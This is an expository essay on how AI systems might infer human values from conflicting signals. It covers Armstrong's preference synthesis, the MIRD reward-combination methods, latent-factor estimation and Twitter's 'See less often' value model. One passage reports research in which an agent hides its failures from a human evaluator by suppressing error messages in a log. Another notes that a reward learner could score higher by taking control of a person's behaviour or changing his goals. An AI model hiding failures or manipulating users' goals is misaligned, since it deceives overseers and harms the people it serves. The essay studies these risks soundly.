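Locating preferences in these models is itself a normative assumption. Armstrong argues for it by pointing out that a person's choices and statements can both misrepresent her preferences. When she knows she is lying about them, it is usually because her words differ from her internal model. The assumption avoids the theorem because two people could behave identically but have different models. It also requires a way to read mental models, which Armstrong considers the more important part of the project, although the second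 part gets most of the attention.

Most of the preferences that a utility function needs don't exist yet, because nobody has considered more than a tiny fraction of possible situations. A system could ask about them, but asking may create the preference. Armstrong's earlier post *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* describes a person who is torn between eating bacon and keeping slim, and who has no opinion on liposuction. He will oppose it if the description begins with lazy people who cheat, but not if it begins with efficient people who optimise. Armstrong proposes averaging over possible futures in which the person forms a view without undue influence, but acknowledges that he lacks a definition of those futures and that one is vital. His later agenda uses short hypothetical questions, which give the questioner less room to steer the answer.

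Meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, then adjust the weights. In the bacon post, each value v has a weight w(v) and endorses or opposes rewards and other values to some degree e. Without meta-preferences, the combined reward is roughly

Σ w(v) · e(v, R) · R

summed over all values v and rewards R. A value can also withdraw support from a reward without supporting its opposite. "I'm not worried about my weight" should reduce the importance of slimness without making the person want to be fat, so Armstrong doesn't let such opposition push a weight below zero.

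Values can refer to each other in circles, so the order in which they adjust one another matters. Armstrong computes the result for every possible order and takes the average. Suppose a person's love of bacon has a weight of 0.5 and their wish to be slim has a weight of 0.3. They also believe that short-term pleasures should matter less, which would cut the weight of bacon by 0.3. If this belief is applied first, bacon drops to 0.2 and slimness outweighs it. If it is applied last, bacon stays at 0.5. The average is 0.35, so bacon outweighs slimness, even though the person's belief, applied in full, would have favoured slimness. Armstrong chose the averaging rule because it always gives an answer, and says there is no real insight in it.

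The later agenda works through the meta-preferences in levels, and *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a largely sympathetic response, describes it as starting at the highest level and updating the procedure after each level. At the lowest level, it adds up preferences about the world by default. Preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to believe only the truth, seem more fragile to Armstrong, so he combines them in a way that avoids losing too much of any one. A person's meta-preferences can override many of these defaults.

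Armstrong wants the result to be a utility function mainly for stability. He argues that agents without one lose value needlessly, so people who gain more control over their own minds will drift towards having one anyway, and may lose things they care about on the way. He rejects reflective equilibrium, in which a person refines her preferences until they fit together, because very simple preferences reach it easily, and a person who cared about nothing would already be in it. This is a fair warning about consistency as a goal, but combining everything into one utility function also requires a good deal of consistency.

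### When a sum contradicts a direct comparison

Armstrong found adding preferences together harder than he had expected. In *toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, he examines his earlier method, which turns each partial preference into a small utility function and adds these together. A version with snacks shows what goes wrong. Suppose Bob prefers an apple to yoghurt and to cake, and prefers yoghurt to cake, to crisps and to a doughnut, all equally strongly. Each comparison adds half a point to the winner and subtracts half a point from the loser.

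| Snack | Simple sum | Armstrong's revised method |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1 | 0.67 |
| Yoghurt | 1 | 0 |
| Cake | −1 | −0.67 |
| Crisps | −0.5 | −1 |
| Doughnut | −0.5 | −1 |

Apple and yoghurt tie in the simple sum, even though Bob prefers the apple in the only direct comparison between them. Yoghurt gains points just because Bob has compared it with more things. If he also preferred yoghurt to biscuits, yoghurt would overtake the apple. The sum also makes the gap between apple and cake too large. The first two comparisons alone would put the apple 1 point above cake. The third also puts the apple only 1 point above cake, but adding it increases the gap to 2.

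The revised method treats each comparison as a spring that pulls two options towards a certain distance from each other. For comparisons between two options, it chooses the utility function U that minimises

Σ wᵢ · [U(betterᵢ) − U(worseᵢ) − wᵢ]²

where wᵢ is the strength of comparison i. With Bob's snacks, this puts the apple above yoghurt and yoghurt above cake.

This fixes the example, but it doesn't guarantee that the result will preserve direct comparisons. Suppose Bob slightly prefers an apple to yoghurt (strength 1), strongly prefers yoghurt to cake (strength 4) and only slightly prefers an apple to cake (strength 1). His ranking is consistent, but the strengths don't add up. The formula's compromise puts the apple about 0.8 points below yoghurt, which contradicts his direct comparison of the two.

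Bob has never compared cake with crisps, but the simple sum ranks crisps higher and the revised method ranks cake higher. If the options fall into groups that no comparison connects, the revised method gives every group the same average utility. When asked why, Armstrong said there was no information to distinguish the groups. So a food that Bob has never thought about gets an average score, and a machine that maximises utility would treat that score like any other.

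Armstrong later ran the whole synthesis on an imaginary agent that sorts small objects. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he invented variations in how the questions were phrased and assumed that a machine-learning system would recognise them as unimportant. The exercise shows that the steps fit together, but the liposuction example suggests that the step he assumed is the hardest.

### Whether anything could show the result to be wrong

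Armstrong describes the final utility function as constructed, not discovered. This is the construction view with a far more elaborate formula than a weighted sum. He argues that theories that posit a true utility function don't provide a reliable way to find it, so a designer who believes she is discovering one may be dangerously overconfident. That is a good reason for caution, but a true utility function could exist even if we have no reliable way to find it.

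One objection to constructing a utility function is that there is nothing to check the result against. This objection is weaker for the inputs than for the formula that combines them, because whether Bob is imagining the cake as something good is a fact about his mind, and a system can get it wrong. Armstrong's agenda therefore involves discovering the inputs and constructing a utility function from them. But even discovering the inputs requires some stipulation, because, as *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* points out, nobody has a principled account of what an AI's model of human thinking is supposed to match.

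Armstrong asks only that the formula be adequate. It shouldn't lead to outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values, and any strong value should have a strong influence unless other values oppose it. The construction is therefore open to criticism, since a formula that fed Bob sugar until he lost a foot to diabetes would fail both tests. But applying the tests requires judging what Bob values, and how strongly, before the formula has combined anything. If those judgements are accurate enough to reject a formula, they are evidence about something other than the formula's output. That puts the construction closer to the evidence view than Armstrong's description suggests. Among adequate formulas, the tests don't determine whether Bob should eat the sugar tonight.

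One way to check a machine's account of Bob's values is to see whether he accepts it, but many people would reject any such account on principle, as Armstrong notes in the bacon post. Armstrong suggests ignoring a person's disagreement if it would be the same whatever the machine said. If the disagreement varies with the answer, the machine can try to reduce it. This distinction is useful because objections that depend on the account carry information about it. Applying the distinction requires knowing how Bob would have responded to answers the machine didn't give.

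The check also fails if the system can change Bob's reactions. Armstrong and Mindermann show why it might do so. If Bob pursues his goals imperfectly, a system that took control of his behaviour and pursued them perfectly would score higher on Bob's own reward function than one that left him alone. It may score even higher by giving him new goals that are easier to satisfy, provided it assigns at least a small probability to those goals counting as his. Bob would then act as though he agreed with the result. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their model doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination, which would be the usual reason to object.

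This matters little where the adequate formulas agree, as they probably do about losing a foot. They are most likely to disagree about situations far from anything Bob has considered, where conventions such as equal averages fill in the missing preferences. Armstrong recommends avoiding futures in which people's moral categories break down, partly because he thinks a large loss is more likely there than a large gain. He has since worked on extending concepts into unfamiliar situations. In another interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he compares this to physics, where the concept of energy changed with relativity but remained recognisably continuous with the old one. Physicists could test by experiment whether they had extended the concept correctly, but a designer who extends Bob's idea of a good life has no equivalent test unless she treats his later judgements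 as evidence about something her formula could get wrong.

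## Alice's toast and cake: what to believe when two signals conflict

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. A system that learns from what she says may infer with high confidence that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her choices may infer just as confidently that she prefers cake. At least one of these conclusions rests on a false assumption. Alice may have mentioned toast only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to cake.

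In Bob's case, all three scores could be accurate, and the difficulty was weighing them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead take the evidence view, in which Alice's words and choices both reflect one hidden reward function. They ask what a system should believe when it doesn't know which signal is misleading.

### How feedback narrows the possibilities

If all of a system's assumptions are true, more feedback can only help. Lazzati and Metelli turn each piece of feedback into a constraint on the reward function. If Alice prefers one dish to another, the reward function must score the preferred dish at least as high as the other. If she demonstrates the best way to do something, no alternative may score higher. New feedback therefore either shrinks the feasible set (the reward functions that fit all the evidence) or leaves it unchanged.

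Narrowing the range of feasible answers can take a lot of feedback. In the paper's experiment, a simulated person travels along a three-lane road and values reaching a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The learner has to estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left (the true answer is 0.39). After six pieces of feedback, the feasible answers still range from −0.62 to 1.02, so the learner can't determine which policy she prefers. The cautious method reports the midpoint, 0.2, which is off by at most 0.82. Most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set, which could double the worst error to 1.64.

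*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares how much demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and emergency stops narrow the set in small grid worlds. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrow it most, because each one implies that the demonstrated route is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point, while a comparison concerns just two routes. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow it most, because they can rank any two routes, including two bad ones that nobody would demonstrate.

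Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward function ambiguous. For example, if everything sweet in Alice's kitchen is also unhealthy, her choices there can't show whether she likes sugar or dislikes healthy food. An observer would need to see her in a kitchen with fruit. Their teaching algorithm therefore first selects environments that reveal different things, then selects feedback within them. The rewards learned this way led to perfect or nearly perfect behaviour in ten environments that the algorithm hadn't used, while those learned from randomly selected feedback did worse.

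The algorithm requires a teacher who already knows the true reward function, and in Alice's case nobody does. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) instead describes a method for the learner. The robot works out which features a person's teaching left underspecified and uses this to choose which options to ask that person to compare.

### What one false assumption does

Let d be how much more Alice values toast than cake. Suppose d is 1, but she is weak-willed and chooses cake. A system that assumes she always picks the best option infers that d is at most 0. This rules out the true value with no sign of an error, because many reward functions still fit.

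If the system also takes her words literally, d must be above 0, and no reward function meets both constraints. The system can at least infer that an assumption is false, but it has no reward function to act on.

One remedy is to loosen the constraint that comes from Alice's choice. The framework that Lazzati and Metelli use lets a demonstrator fall short of the best possible result by up to t, so setting t means deciding how much to trust her choices. If t is 2, choosing cake implies only that d is at most 2, which is compatible with what Alice says. But then her words alone rule out a preference for cake, so the system is wrong if she was trying to impress her friends.

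Using probabilities instead of strict constraints doesn't remove the problem. The usual Bayesian method multiplies the likelihoods, meaning how probable each signal would be if a given reward function R were the true one:

P(R | words, choices) ∝ P(R) · P(words | R) · P(choices | R)

Suppose Alice's words suggest that d is 3, her choices suggest that it is −3, and the system models the error in each signal as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the system starts out treating all values of d as equally likely, combining the signals gives a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.71. The system is now almost certain that Alice is close to indifferent, even though each signal is strong evidence against that. It is also more confident than it would be with either signal alone.

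The result would be identical if both signals had pointed to 0. The conflict shows only in the raw product, whose peak is about 8,000 times lower than it would be if the signals agreed. The system then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, which removes this sign of disagreement.

A better model of Alice, such as one that allowed for weakness of will or large errors, would help. But no model of her will be perfect, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues look for a method that becomes less certain when its inputs conflict.

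### Mixing behaviour instead of rewards

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) builds on inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017. People who write a reward function usually test and adjust it until the behaviour looks right. So the function is good evidence of what they want in the situations they tested, and weaker evidence of what they want elsewhere. MIRD extends this idea to two reward functions, such as one learned from Alice's words and one learned from her choices.

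1. Draw a random number b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a batch of trajectories, which are records of what an agent does from start to finish. With probability b, a trajectory comes from an agent that pursues the first reward function. Otherwise it comes from one that pursues the second.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward function that explains the whole batch, as if a single person had produced it.
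4. Repeat with a new b, and collect the results into a distribution over reward functions.

Suppose seven of ten simulated agents make cake and three make toast. The inferred reward function then assigns cake a reward about 0.85 higher than toast, because an agent with a rationality of 1 would make cake 70% of the time at that difference. (Rationality, written k, corresponds to β in the standard model of choice.) Other batches contain only cake or only toast, so the distribution includes both of Alice's apparent preferences and a range of mixtures.

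MIRD guarantees that, whatever the true reward function is, following any reward function in the distribution leads to results at least as good as following the worse of the two inputs. The proof assumes that reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of cakes and toasts. An agent that follows an inferred reward function produces, on average, the same features as the batch, so its true value is a weighted average of what the two inputs would achieve, which can't be below the lower of them.

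This holds only if the agent plans by soft value iteration, which picks better actions more often but not always, and uses the same k as the inference step. Suppose, for example, that Alice can also have a third dish, a platter with 0.9 of a portion of cake and 0.9 of a portion of toast. One input gives 1 point for a full portion of cake, and the other gives 1 point for a full portion of toast. With k at 1, an agent following either input picks the platter about 40% of the time. An evenly mixed batch then leads to a reward function that gives cake and toast about 0.35 points each.

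An agent that always takes the highest-scoring option would choose cake under one input and toast under the other, but under the combined function it would choose the platter every time. If Alice is better off eating less, the platter is worse for her than either the cake or the toast. The two kinds of planning converge as k grows.

The guarantee is also modest. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that it makes MIRD no worse than following one of the inputs at random, so picking an input at random would meet the same guarantee. The advantage of a distribution must come from how an agent can use it.

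### Acting before the question is settled

A household robot that had to learn how Alice wants her walls painted before it would bake a cake would be useless. It has to do something helpful now, ask about things that matter, and avoid steps that would stop it from giving her what she turns out to want. Krasheninnikov and colleagues derive four desiderata for the distribution from these needs:

- Either input may be wrong about any single feature, so the distribution should include every reward function that takes each feature's weight from one input or the other.
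- The distribution should include all the trade-offs between features that lie between those of the inputs.
- Where both inputs lead to the same behaviour, most reward functions in the distribution should lead to it too.
- The behaviour that each input favours should be about equally likely.

They illustrate the need for intermediate trade-offs with an assistant that books flights. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually taken cheaper ones. The assistant turns her words into a reward function that subtracts 1 point per dollar and 9 per hour, and her past bookings into one that subtracts 9 points per dollar and 1 per hour. An hour of her time is worth $9 under the first and about 11 cents under the second. Four flights are available.

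| Flight | Best choice if an hour is worth |
|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | Less than $0.25 |
| $2, 5 hours | $0.25 to $1.33 |
| $6, 2 hours | $1.33 to $3 |
| $9, 1 hour | More than $3 |

The inputs favour the flights at the two ends, but a person torn between saving money and saving time could easily want one of the two in between. The assistant should keep all four as possibilities and ask her a question, such as whether she would pay $4 more to save three hours. Her answer would separate the two cheaper flights from the two more expensive ones.

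MIRD handles this example badly. Its simulated agents almost always book the $1 or $9 flight. To explain a batch with many bookings of each, a reward function has to rank both flights above the two compromises. A weighted sum of cost and time can do this only if both weights are positive, which means it rewards spending more money and more time on planes. With these four flights, the assistant would still book one of the two that the inputs favour, but if an airline added a ten-hour flight for $10, it would choose that. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that MIRD lacks intermediate trade-offs when its inputs conflict on more than one feature.

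A variant of MIRD, called MIRD-IF (for "independent features"), draws its simulated agents from every reward function that takes each weight from one input or the other. For flights, one of these reward functions subtracts 1 point per dollar and 1 per hour, which makes the $2 flight best. The table compares MIRD and MIRD-IF with adding the inputs together and with multiplying bell curves, as in the calculation of Alice's indifference.

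| Desideratum | MIRD | MIRD-IF | Adding | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each weight from either input | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Intermediate trade-offs | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trust in what both inputs agree on | Strong | Weak | Medium | None |
| Balance between the two behaviours | Yes | Yes | No | No |

If both inputs lead to the same result on some feature, every reward function from MIRD leads to that result too. MIRD-IF gives up most of this guarantee, keeping it only when all the mixed reward functions already lead to the same behaviour. MIRD-IF may also take a lot of computation, because the number of mixed functions doubles with each feature on which the inputs differ, reaching more than a million with 20 such features.

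### Flour, dough and pasta

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the methods in a simulated kitchen. An agent can turn flour into dough and then turn the dough into cake or toast, or it can turn the flour directly into pasta. None of these steps is reversible. To keep its options open, the agent picks the action a that maximises

Q(s, a) − λ · E[max(0, Q_R(s, nothing) − Q_R(s, a))]

where Q(s, a) is the total reward it expects after taking action a in situation s. The second term is a penalty for making some possible reward function R harder to satisfy than if the agent had done nothing, averaged over the distribution. The number λ sets how much this matters.

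In the main test, one input gives 3 points for cake and none for toast, and the other gives the reverse. Both give 1 point for pasta. Neither input would lead an agent to make pasta, so an agent that trusts this agreement should make dough and wait to learn more. But each input may be wrong about the food it gives 3 points. If cake and toast are both worth nothing, pasta is best, and the agent should leave the flour alone.

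MIRD made dough, and MIRD-IF kept the flour. When the inputs were added together, the agent made cake or toast without waiting. No method can satisfy both lines of reasoning, because they lead to opposite actions from the same evidence. A designer has to judge, using information beyond the inputs, whether the inputs are likely to be wrong about separate features or whether their agreement is informative.

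Another test started with a cake already in the kitchen. One input, from a method that infers what people want from the state they have left a room in, gave cake about 0.1 points, and the other gave it 1 point. The agent made another cake under every method of combining the inputs except multiplying bell curves. That method left a roughly 22% chance that cake was bad, so the agent held back. The width of the resulting curve depends only on the assumed errors, not on whether the inputs agree, which is why the agent was too cautious here and too confident about Alice's indifference.

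The researchers also made the inputs unequal, with 1 point for toast in one and between 0.01 and 0.7 for cake in the other. When the two rewards were added, the agent always made toast. Both versions of MIRD were the least likely to favour toast, because they mix behaviours rather than scores, so larger numbers give an input less extra influence. This partly avoids the problem with Bob's rating scale, where doubling his approval scores could change what he ate. However, the inference step sometimes gave dough a negative reward, and the agent then did nothing.

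These results come from a tiny environment in which the software had a complete model of what every action would do. The agent planned with ordinary value iteration, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover it. In a realistic setting, running inverse reinforcement learning for every sample might take too long.

### Learning from several feedback types

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) worked at a larger scale, with ten simulated tasks such as walking and driving. They generated six types of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a score for a group of similar situations) and comparisons between descriptions. They trained a separate reward model on 10,000 examples of each type, then used these models to train agents.

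The two types of feedback based on descriptions generally did best, but demonstrations did best on a swimming task. Descriptions were also the most robust to added noise, while ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy. A reward model's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted how well an agent trained on that model would perform. For a simulated humanoid, for example, models that correlated weakly with the true reward still produced nearly expert agents.

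The researchers then combined all six models, either by a simple average or by giving more weight to models with more certain predictions. On a running task, the combination matched the best single type. On a walking task, it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse. In preliminary experiments, combinations that left out corrections, the worst-performing type, did better. So adding a signal can make the result worse even when nobody is insincere or weak-willed.

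These experiments can't show what happens in a case like Alice's, because all the feedback came from one true reward function or from expert agents trained on it. The feedback types could be noisy, but none reflected a different goal.

Some of the same researchers later replaced averaging with a single Bayesian inference. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) models separately how comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops arise, then multiplies their likelihoods. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly what an agent achieves with the true reward, the method scored between 94 and 100 on three grid worlds and a lunar landing task. Averaging separately trained models scored 94 on one grid world but 47 to 60 on the other three tasks. Demonstrations alone scored 116 on the landing task, higher than the combination.

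Baur and colleagues also gave the method false assumptions, such as that people are more reliable than they are. With a false assumption about comparisons, ratings or stops, the method kept at least 90% of its performance in two grid worlds, whereas methods that used only one type of feedback fell to as little as 10%. Multiplying likelihoods can therefore work well when one signal is wrong and the others outweigh it. But a false assumption about demonstrations cut performance to between 38% and 50%, about as much as false assumptions about all four types of feedback did.

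They present it as an advantage that nobody has to set weights for the different types of signal. But each type's influence depends on how noisy the designer assumes it to be, so these assumptions act as weights. Demonstrations are probably the weak point because the model treats each demonstrated action as strong evidence, so Alice's cake would count heavily.

### When both signals share an error

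All these methods rely on disagreement between the inputs to reveal mistakes. Suppose Alice has coeliac disease, so wheat makes her ill, but she doesn't know it. She says she wants toast and she chooses cake, both of which contain wheat. The inputs agree that wheat is acceptable, and MIRD would act on that agreement and bake. MIRD-IF would do no better, because it takes each weight from one of the inputs and neither counts wheat against a dish. The guarantee still holds, but it doesn't protect her, because following either input would make her ill. Asking her more questions wouldn't help, since she would still answer as if wheat were safe for her.

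*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of error in people who evaluate AI systems. In one example, an agent installs software while the evaluator sees only a log, and the agent can suppress error messages. An evaluator who takes a clean log as a good sign will prefer the attempt in which the agent hid its failure, and training on her preferences then teaches the agent to hide failures. Her ratings would contain the same mistake as her comparisons, because she would base both on the log.

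A system can do better if its training accounts for what the evaluator can see. In four simulated cases, standard training never produced the best policy, while training that accounted for the evaluator's limited view produced it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck. In that case and in the one that failed, the evaluator's feedback left the reward function ambiguous even though the system had a correct model of her beliefs.

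Adding more people helps only with errors that differ between them. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, consider an agent that learns over K rounds from M sources, each of which compares its behaviour with a fixed reference. The sources depart from an ideal judge by up to a total of ω over all the rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the agent's total shortfall from the best policy is at most

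√(K/M) + ω

With 10,000 rounds and an ω of 50, going from one source to 100 reduces the first term from 100 to 10, but the ω term stays at 50. Shi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on ω in the worst case. Pooling all the feedback as though it were unbiased can produce a much larger shortfall, which grows as ω√K and is about 5,000 in this example.

Caution that depends on measured uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes a system that measures how much its own estimates disagree and how much people's ratings vary, and uses both to control how far it pursues a reward. The paper explicitly assumes that this uncertainty limits how wrong the reward can be. In Alice's case, every signal indicates that food with wheat is fine, so the system would be least cautious about the food that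 harms her.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the shared mistake would help. Lang and colleagues mention combining many cheap evaluations with a few expensive ones in which the evaluator sees everything. For Alice, the expensive evaluation might be a blood test, whose result doesn't depend on what she believes about wheat.

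## Twitter's estimate of what users value

A blood test could expose Alice's mistake about wheat because its errors are unrelated to hers. If a system has three signals with unrelated errors, it can use the correlations between them to work out how closely each one follows a target that nobody observes. This is the simplest case in which data identify a latent variable, and it shows what social media companies' larger models have to assume.

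### Three signals and one hidden factor

Suppose a platform measures how often people share each post, how often they reply to it and how highly they rate it in a survey. Rescale each signal to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and assume that

xᵢ = aᵢV + eᵢ

where V is the hidden factor, also with a variance of 1, and eᵢ is the error in signal i. The number aᵢ is the signal's loading, which here equals its correlation with V. If the errors are unrelated to V and to each other, two signals correlate only because both depend on V, so the correlation between the first two is c₁₂ = a₁a₂. The other pairs work the same way, which gives

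a₁² = c₁₂ · c₁₃ / c₂₃

because a₂ and a₃ cancel out. With correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, the loadings are 0.8 for shares, 0.7 for replies and 0.6 for survey ratings.

Two signals aren't enough, because they give only one correlation. A correlation of 0.56 could come from loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, or 1 and 0.56, so the platform couldn't even tell which signal was better.

*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen et al., 2020) uses a version of this formula to label training data from rough sources, such as a rule that searches television captions for a politician's name. The formula gives the size of each loading but not its sign. If all three loadings change sign, the product of any two stays the same, so the correlations fit equally well if shares, replies and ratings all show how much people dislike a post. Bob's mirror image raised the same problem. Fu and colleagues settle the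 sign by assuming that their sources are better than random on average. Their method also requires knowing which sources make related errors.

That second requirement is harder to meet on a social media platform. Suppose posts that make people angry attract extra shares and replies whether or not people value them, and this adds 0.20 to the correlation between shares and replies. The true loadings are the same as before, but the formula now gives 0.93 for shares, 0.82 for replies and 0.52 for survey ratings, so the estimated factor partly reflects anger. The system gives survey ratings, the only signal that anger doesn't distort, 7% of the weight in its best estimate of V, when accounting for the shared error would give them 27%. Its combined score has a correlation of about 0.83 with V, close to the 0.85 that the best weights would achieve, but the system overestimates this correlation as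 0.95.

The mistake can't be detected from the data, because three loadings can reproduce these three correlations exactly. A fourth signal would allow a check, since c₁₂ · c₃₄ should equal c₁₃ · c₂₄. The two products would differ if only shares and replies had an error in common. But they would still be equal if anger raised all four signals in proportion to their loadings, and the common factor would then be a mixture of value and anger.

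### Agreement about the wrong thing

In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) prove a related result about panels of language models that grade written answers. The graders may agree because an answer is good, but also because it is long or neatly formatted. Suppose their scores depend on two hidden factors of equal strength, quality and style, each with its own pattern of influence on the graders. Rotating the two patterns into each other produces a different pair of factors that predicts exactly the same distribution of scores, so even an unlimited number of scores can't show which factor is quality.

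One solution is to assume that quality affects the graders' scores more than any shared bias does. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, make this assumption by default when the scores are continuous, and suggest using a small set of human-rated answers when it is doubtful. Shin and Sala instead alter an answer's formatting or length, try to keep its quality fixed, and see which scores change. Their method beat existing ones on 11 of 12 datasets. On Yelp reviews, for example, it reduced the average error from 0.694 to 0.508.

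This works for grading because people can usually tell whether a rewrite has preserved the content. Doing the same for value is much harder, because a platform that rephrased an angry post in calm language would have to know whether people value the two versions equally.

### The "See less often" button

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used an anchor instead. Platforms typically rank content by a weighted sum of user behaviours, and somebody has to choose the weights. Milli and colleagues wanted to use data to estimate how much each behaviour reveals about what users value. They studied notifications selected by Twitter's software, such as one telling a user that someone had tweeted after a long silence. In their model, a hidden variable V is 1 if the user values a notification and 0 if she doesn't, and the goal is to find the probability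 that V is 1 given everything she did.

Their anchor is a button labelled "See less often", which users can press on a notification. They assume that nobody presses it on a notification they value:

P(V = 1 | pressed) = 0

The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect the probabilities of others. The anchor, here the button press, must satisfy three assumptions. First, whatever else a user does, her chance of pressing the button must depend on whether she values the notification. Second, pressing it must not influence her other behaviours, which is reasonable because people usually give such feedback last. Third, once she has pressed it, the behaviours that led up to the press must give no further information about value, so a press after reading the whole tweet is the same evidence as a press after a glance.

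Invented numbers show how the calculation works. Suppose users value 500 of 1,000 notifications and press the button on 100. Since they never press it on one they value, they press it on 20% of the 500 they don't value. They also reply to 40 notifications, and press the button on 2 of these. If U is the number of replies to unvalued notifications and W the number of replies to valued ones, then

2 = 0.2U

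38 = 0.8U + W

so U is 10, W is 30, and a notification that gets a reply has a 75% chance of being valued. Milli and colleagues write such pairs of equations as z = Pμ, where z holds the two observed quantities, μ the two unknown ones and P the probabilities of pressing or not pressing the button. Inverting the matrix gives the answer, μ = P⁻¹z. The inverse exists only if users press the button at different rates on valued and unvalued notifications, which is why the first assumption is needed.

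In this simple version, the result depends on one ratio:

P(V = 0 | behaviour) = 0.5 × (rate of presses after the behaviour) / (overall rate of presses)

Users press the button after 5% of replies and on 10% of notifications overall, so the chance that a notification with a reply is unvalued is 25%. But suppose they click on 300 notifications and press the button on 75 of them, because they want to see a tweet before dismissing it. The rate after a click is then 25%, which is 2.5 times the overall rate. The formula gives a 125% chance that a clicked notification is unvalued, and therefore a −25% chance that it is valued.

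### Three models of the same notifications

Milli and colleagues fitted three versions of the model to three days of data on users' interactions with these notifications. All three start with a probability of 0.5 that a user values a notification. The first assumes that behaviours are independent of each other, given whether the user values the notification. The second adds arrows for behaviours that must come before others, such as opening a tweet before replying to it. The third, the full model, also has arrows from clicking and opening to the "See less often" button. The table gives the estimated probability that a user values a notification after each behaviour.

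| Behaviour | Independent behaviours | Required steps added | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opting out of notifications | −99.74 | −0.932 | −0.072 |
| Clicking | −1.194 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watching a video | −0.475 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Replying | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Favouriting | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Lingering over 20 seconds | 0.019 | 0.296 | 0.991 |

The first model gave negative probabilities for 8 of 13 behaviours, an obvious sign of a false assumption. Its figure for clicking implies, by the ratio formula, that users pressed the button about 4.4 times as often after a click as overall. The second model was more dangerous because most of its numbers were possible, though they looked wrong. It counted clicks and most other behaviours as evidence against value. A company that trusted it would have sent users fewer of the notifications they opened.

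This happened because users are more likely to press the button after they click or open a notification, even though they don't have to do either first. Adding the two extra arrows to account for this raised the estimate for a click from 0.316 to 0.652, and the estimate for lingering more than 20 seconds from 0.296 to 0.991, with no change in the data.

The full model also captures a distinction that would be awkward to set by hand. Spending a long time in the app is strong evidence of value after a user opens a notification from her phone's home screen (0.906), but weaker evidence after she clicks on it in the notifications tab (0.641), because she was already using the app. Milli and colleagues point out that the model can be refitted as the platform changes. For instance, when Twitter began to play videos automatically, watching one presumably became weaker evidence of value. Refitting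 can correct for this as long as the button keeps its meaning.

### Where the estimate for a click comes from

Because the extra arrows let clicking affect the chance of a press, button presses can't be used to estimate how many clicked notifications users value. That number is now one of the inputs. Milli and colleagues estimate it by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones that an algorithm had chosen. They assume that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the algorithm's.

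Suppose users in the invented example clicked on 20% of random notifications and 30% of the algorithm's. If users value none of the random notifications, they click on 20% of the notifications they don't value. Half of the algorithm's notifications are valued, so users must click on 40% of those for the overall rate to be 30%. Valued notifications therefore get 200 of the 300 clicks, and the probability of value after a click is 0.67 instead of −0.25. Users pressed the button on 75 of the 100 unvalued notifications they clicked on, so not pressing it after a click is now strong evidence of value. If every reply follows a click, this raises the probability of value after a reply from 0.75 to 0.93.

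The 0.67 would be the same if the button didn't exist. It depends on the assumption that the algorithm's notifications get more clicks only because users value more of them. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm Twitter had optimised for clicks could attract them for other reasons. If it had learned to pick catchy notifications, people might also click on 30% of the ones they didn't value. A click would then be no evidence of value, but the method would still return 0.67. The historical data can therefore reintroduce the bias towards engagement that the anchor was supposed to remove.

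The assumption that random notifications are worthless is also crude, since users must have welcomed a few of them. The prior of 0.5 matters less. Milli and colleagues argue that it only rescales the estimates, and in the simple version of the model it does leave the ranking of behaviours unchanged.

A few random exceptions to the assumption about the button change the estimates only a little. If 10% of presses in the example were on valued notifications, the first estimate for replies would go from 0.75 to about 0.81. Systematic exceptions are more serious. The woman who watches videos in bed wishes she watched fewer, but she might never press "See less often" on the one that is playing. People enjoying an argument may not press it either. The anchor captures only dislike that people notice and act on at the time, so tempting content can look valuable. For this reason, *Recommendation and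 Temptation* (2024) proposes estimating two hidden quantities, enrichment and temptation, and separating them with behavioural data and direct feedback, including feedback about what people could be doing outside the platform.

### What would count as evidence

Since value is meant to differ from engagement, a rise in clicks can't show that the estimate is right. Milli and colleagues turn to educational and psychological testing, where the standard handbook lists five kinds of evidence that a test measures what it is supposed to. They report only one, evidence based on internal structure, which shows whether the parts of a measurement relate to each other as theory predicts.

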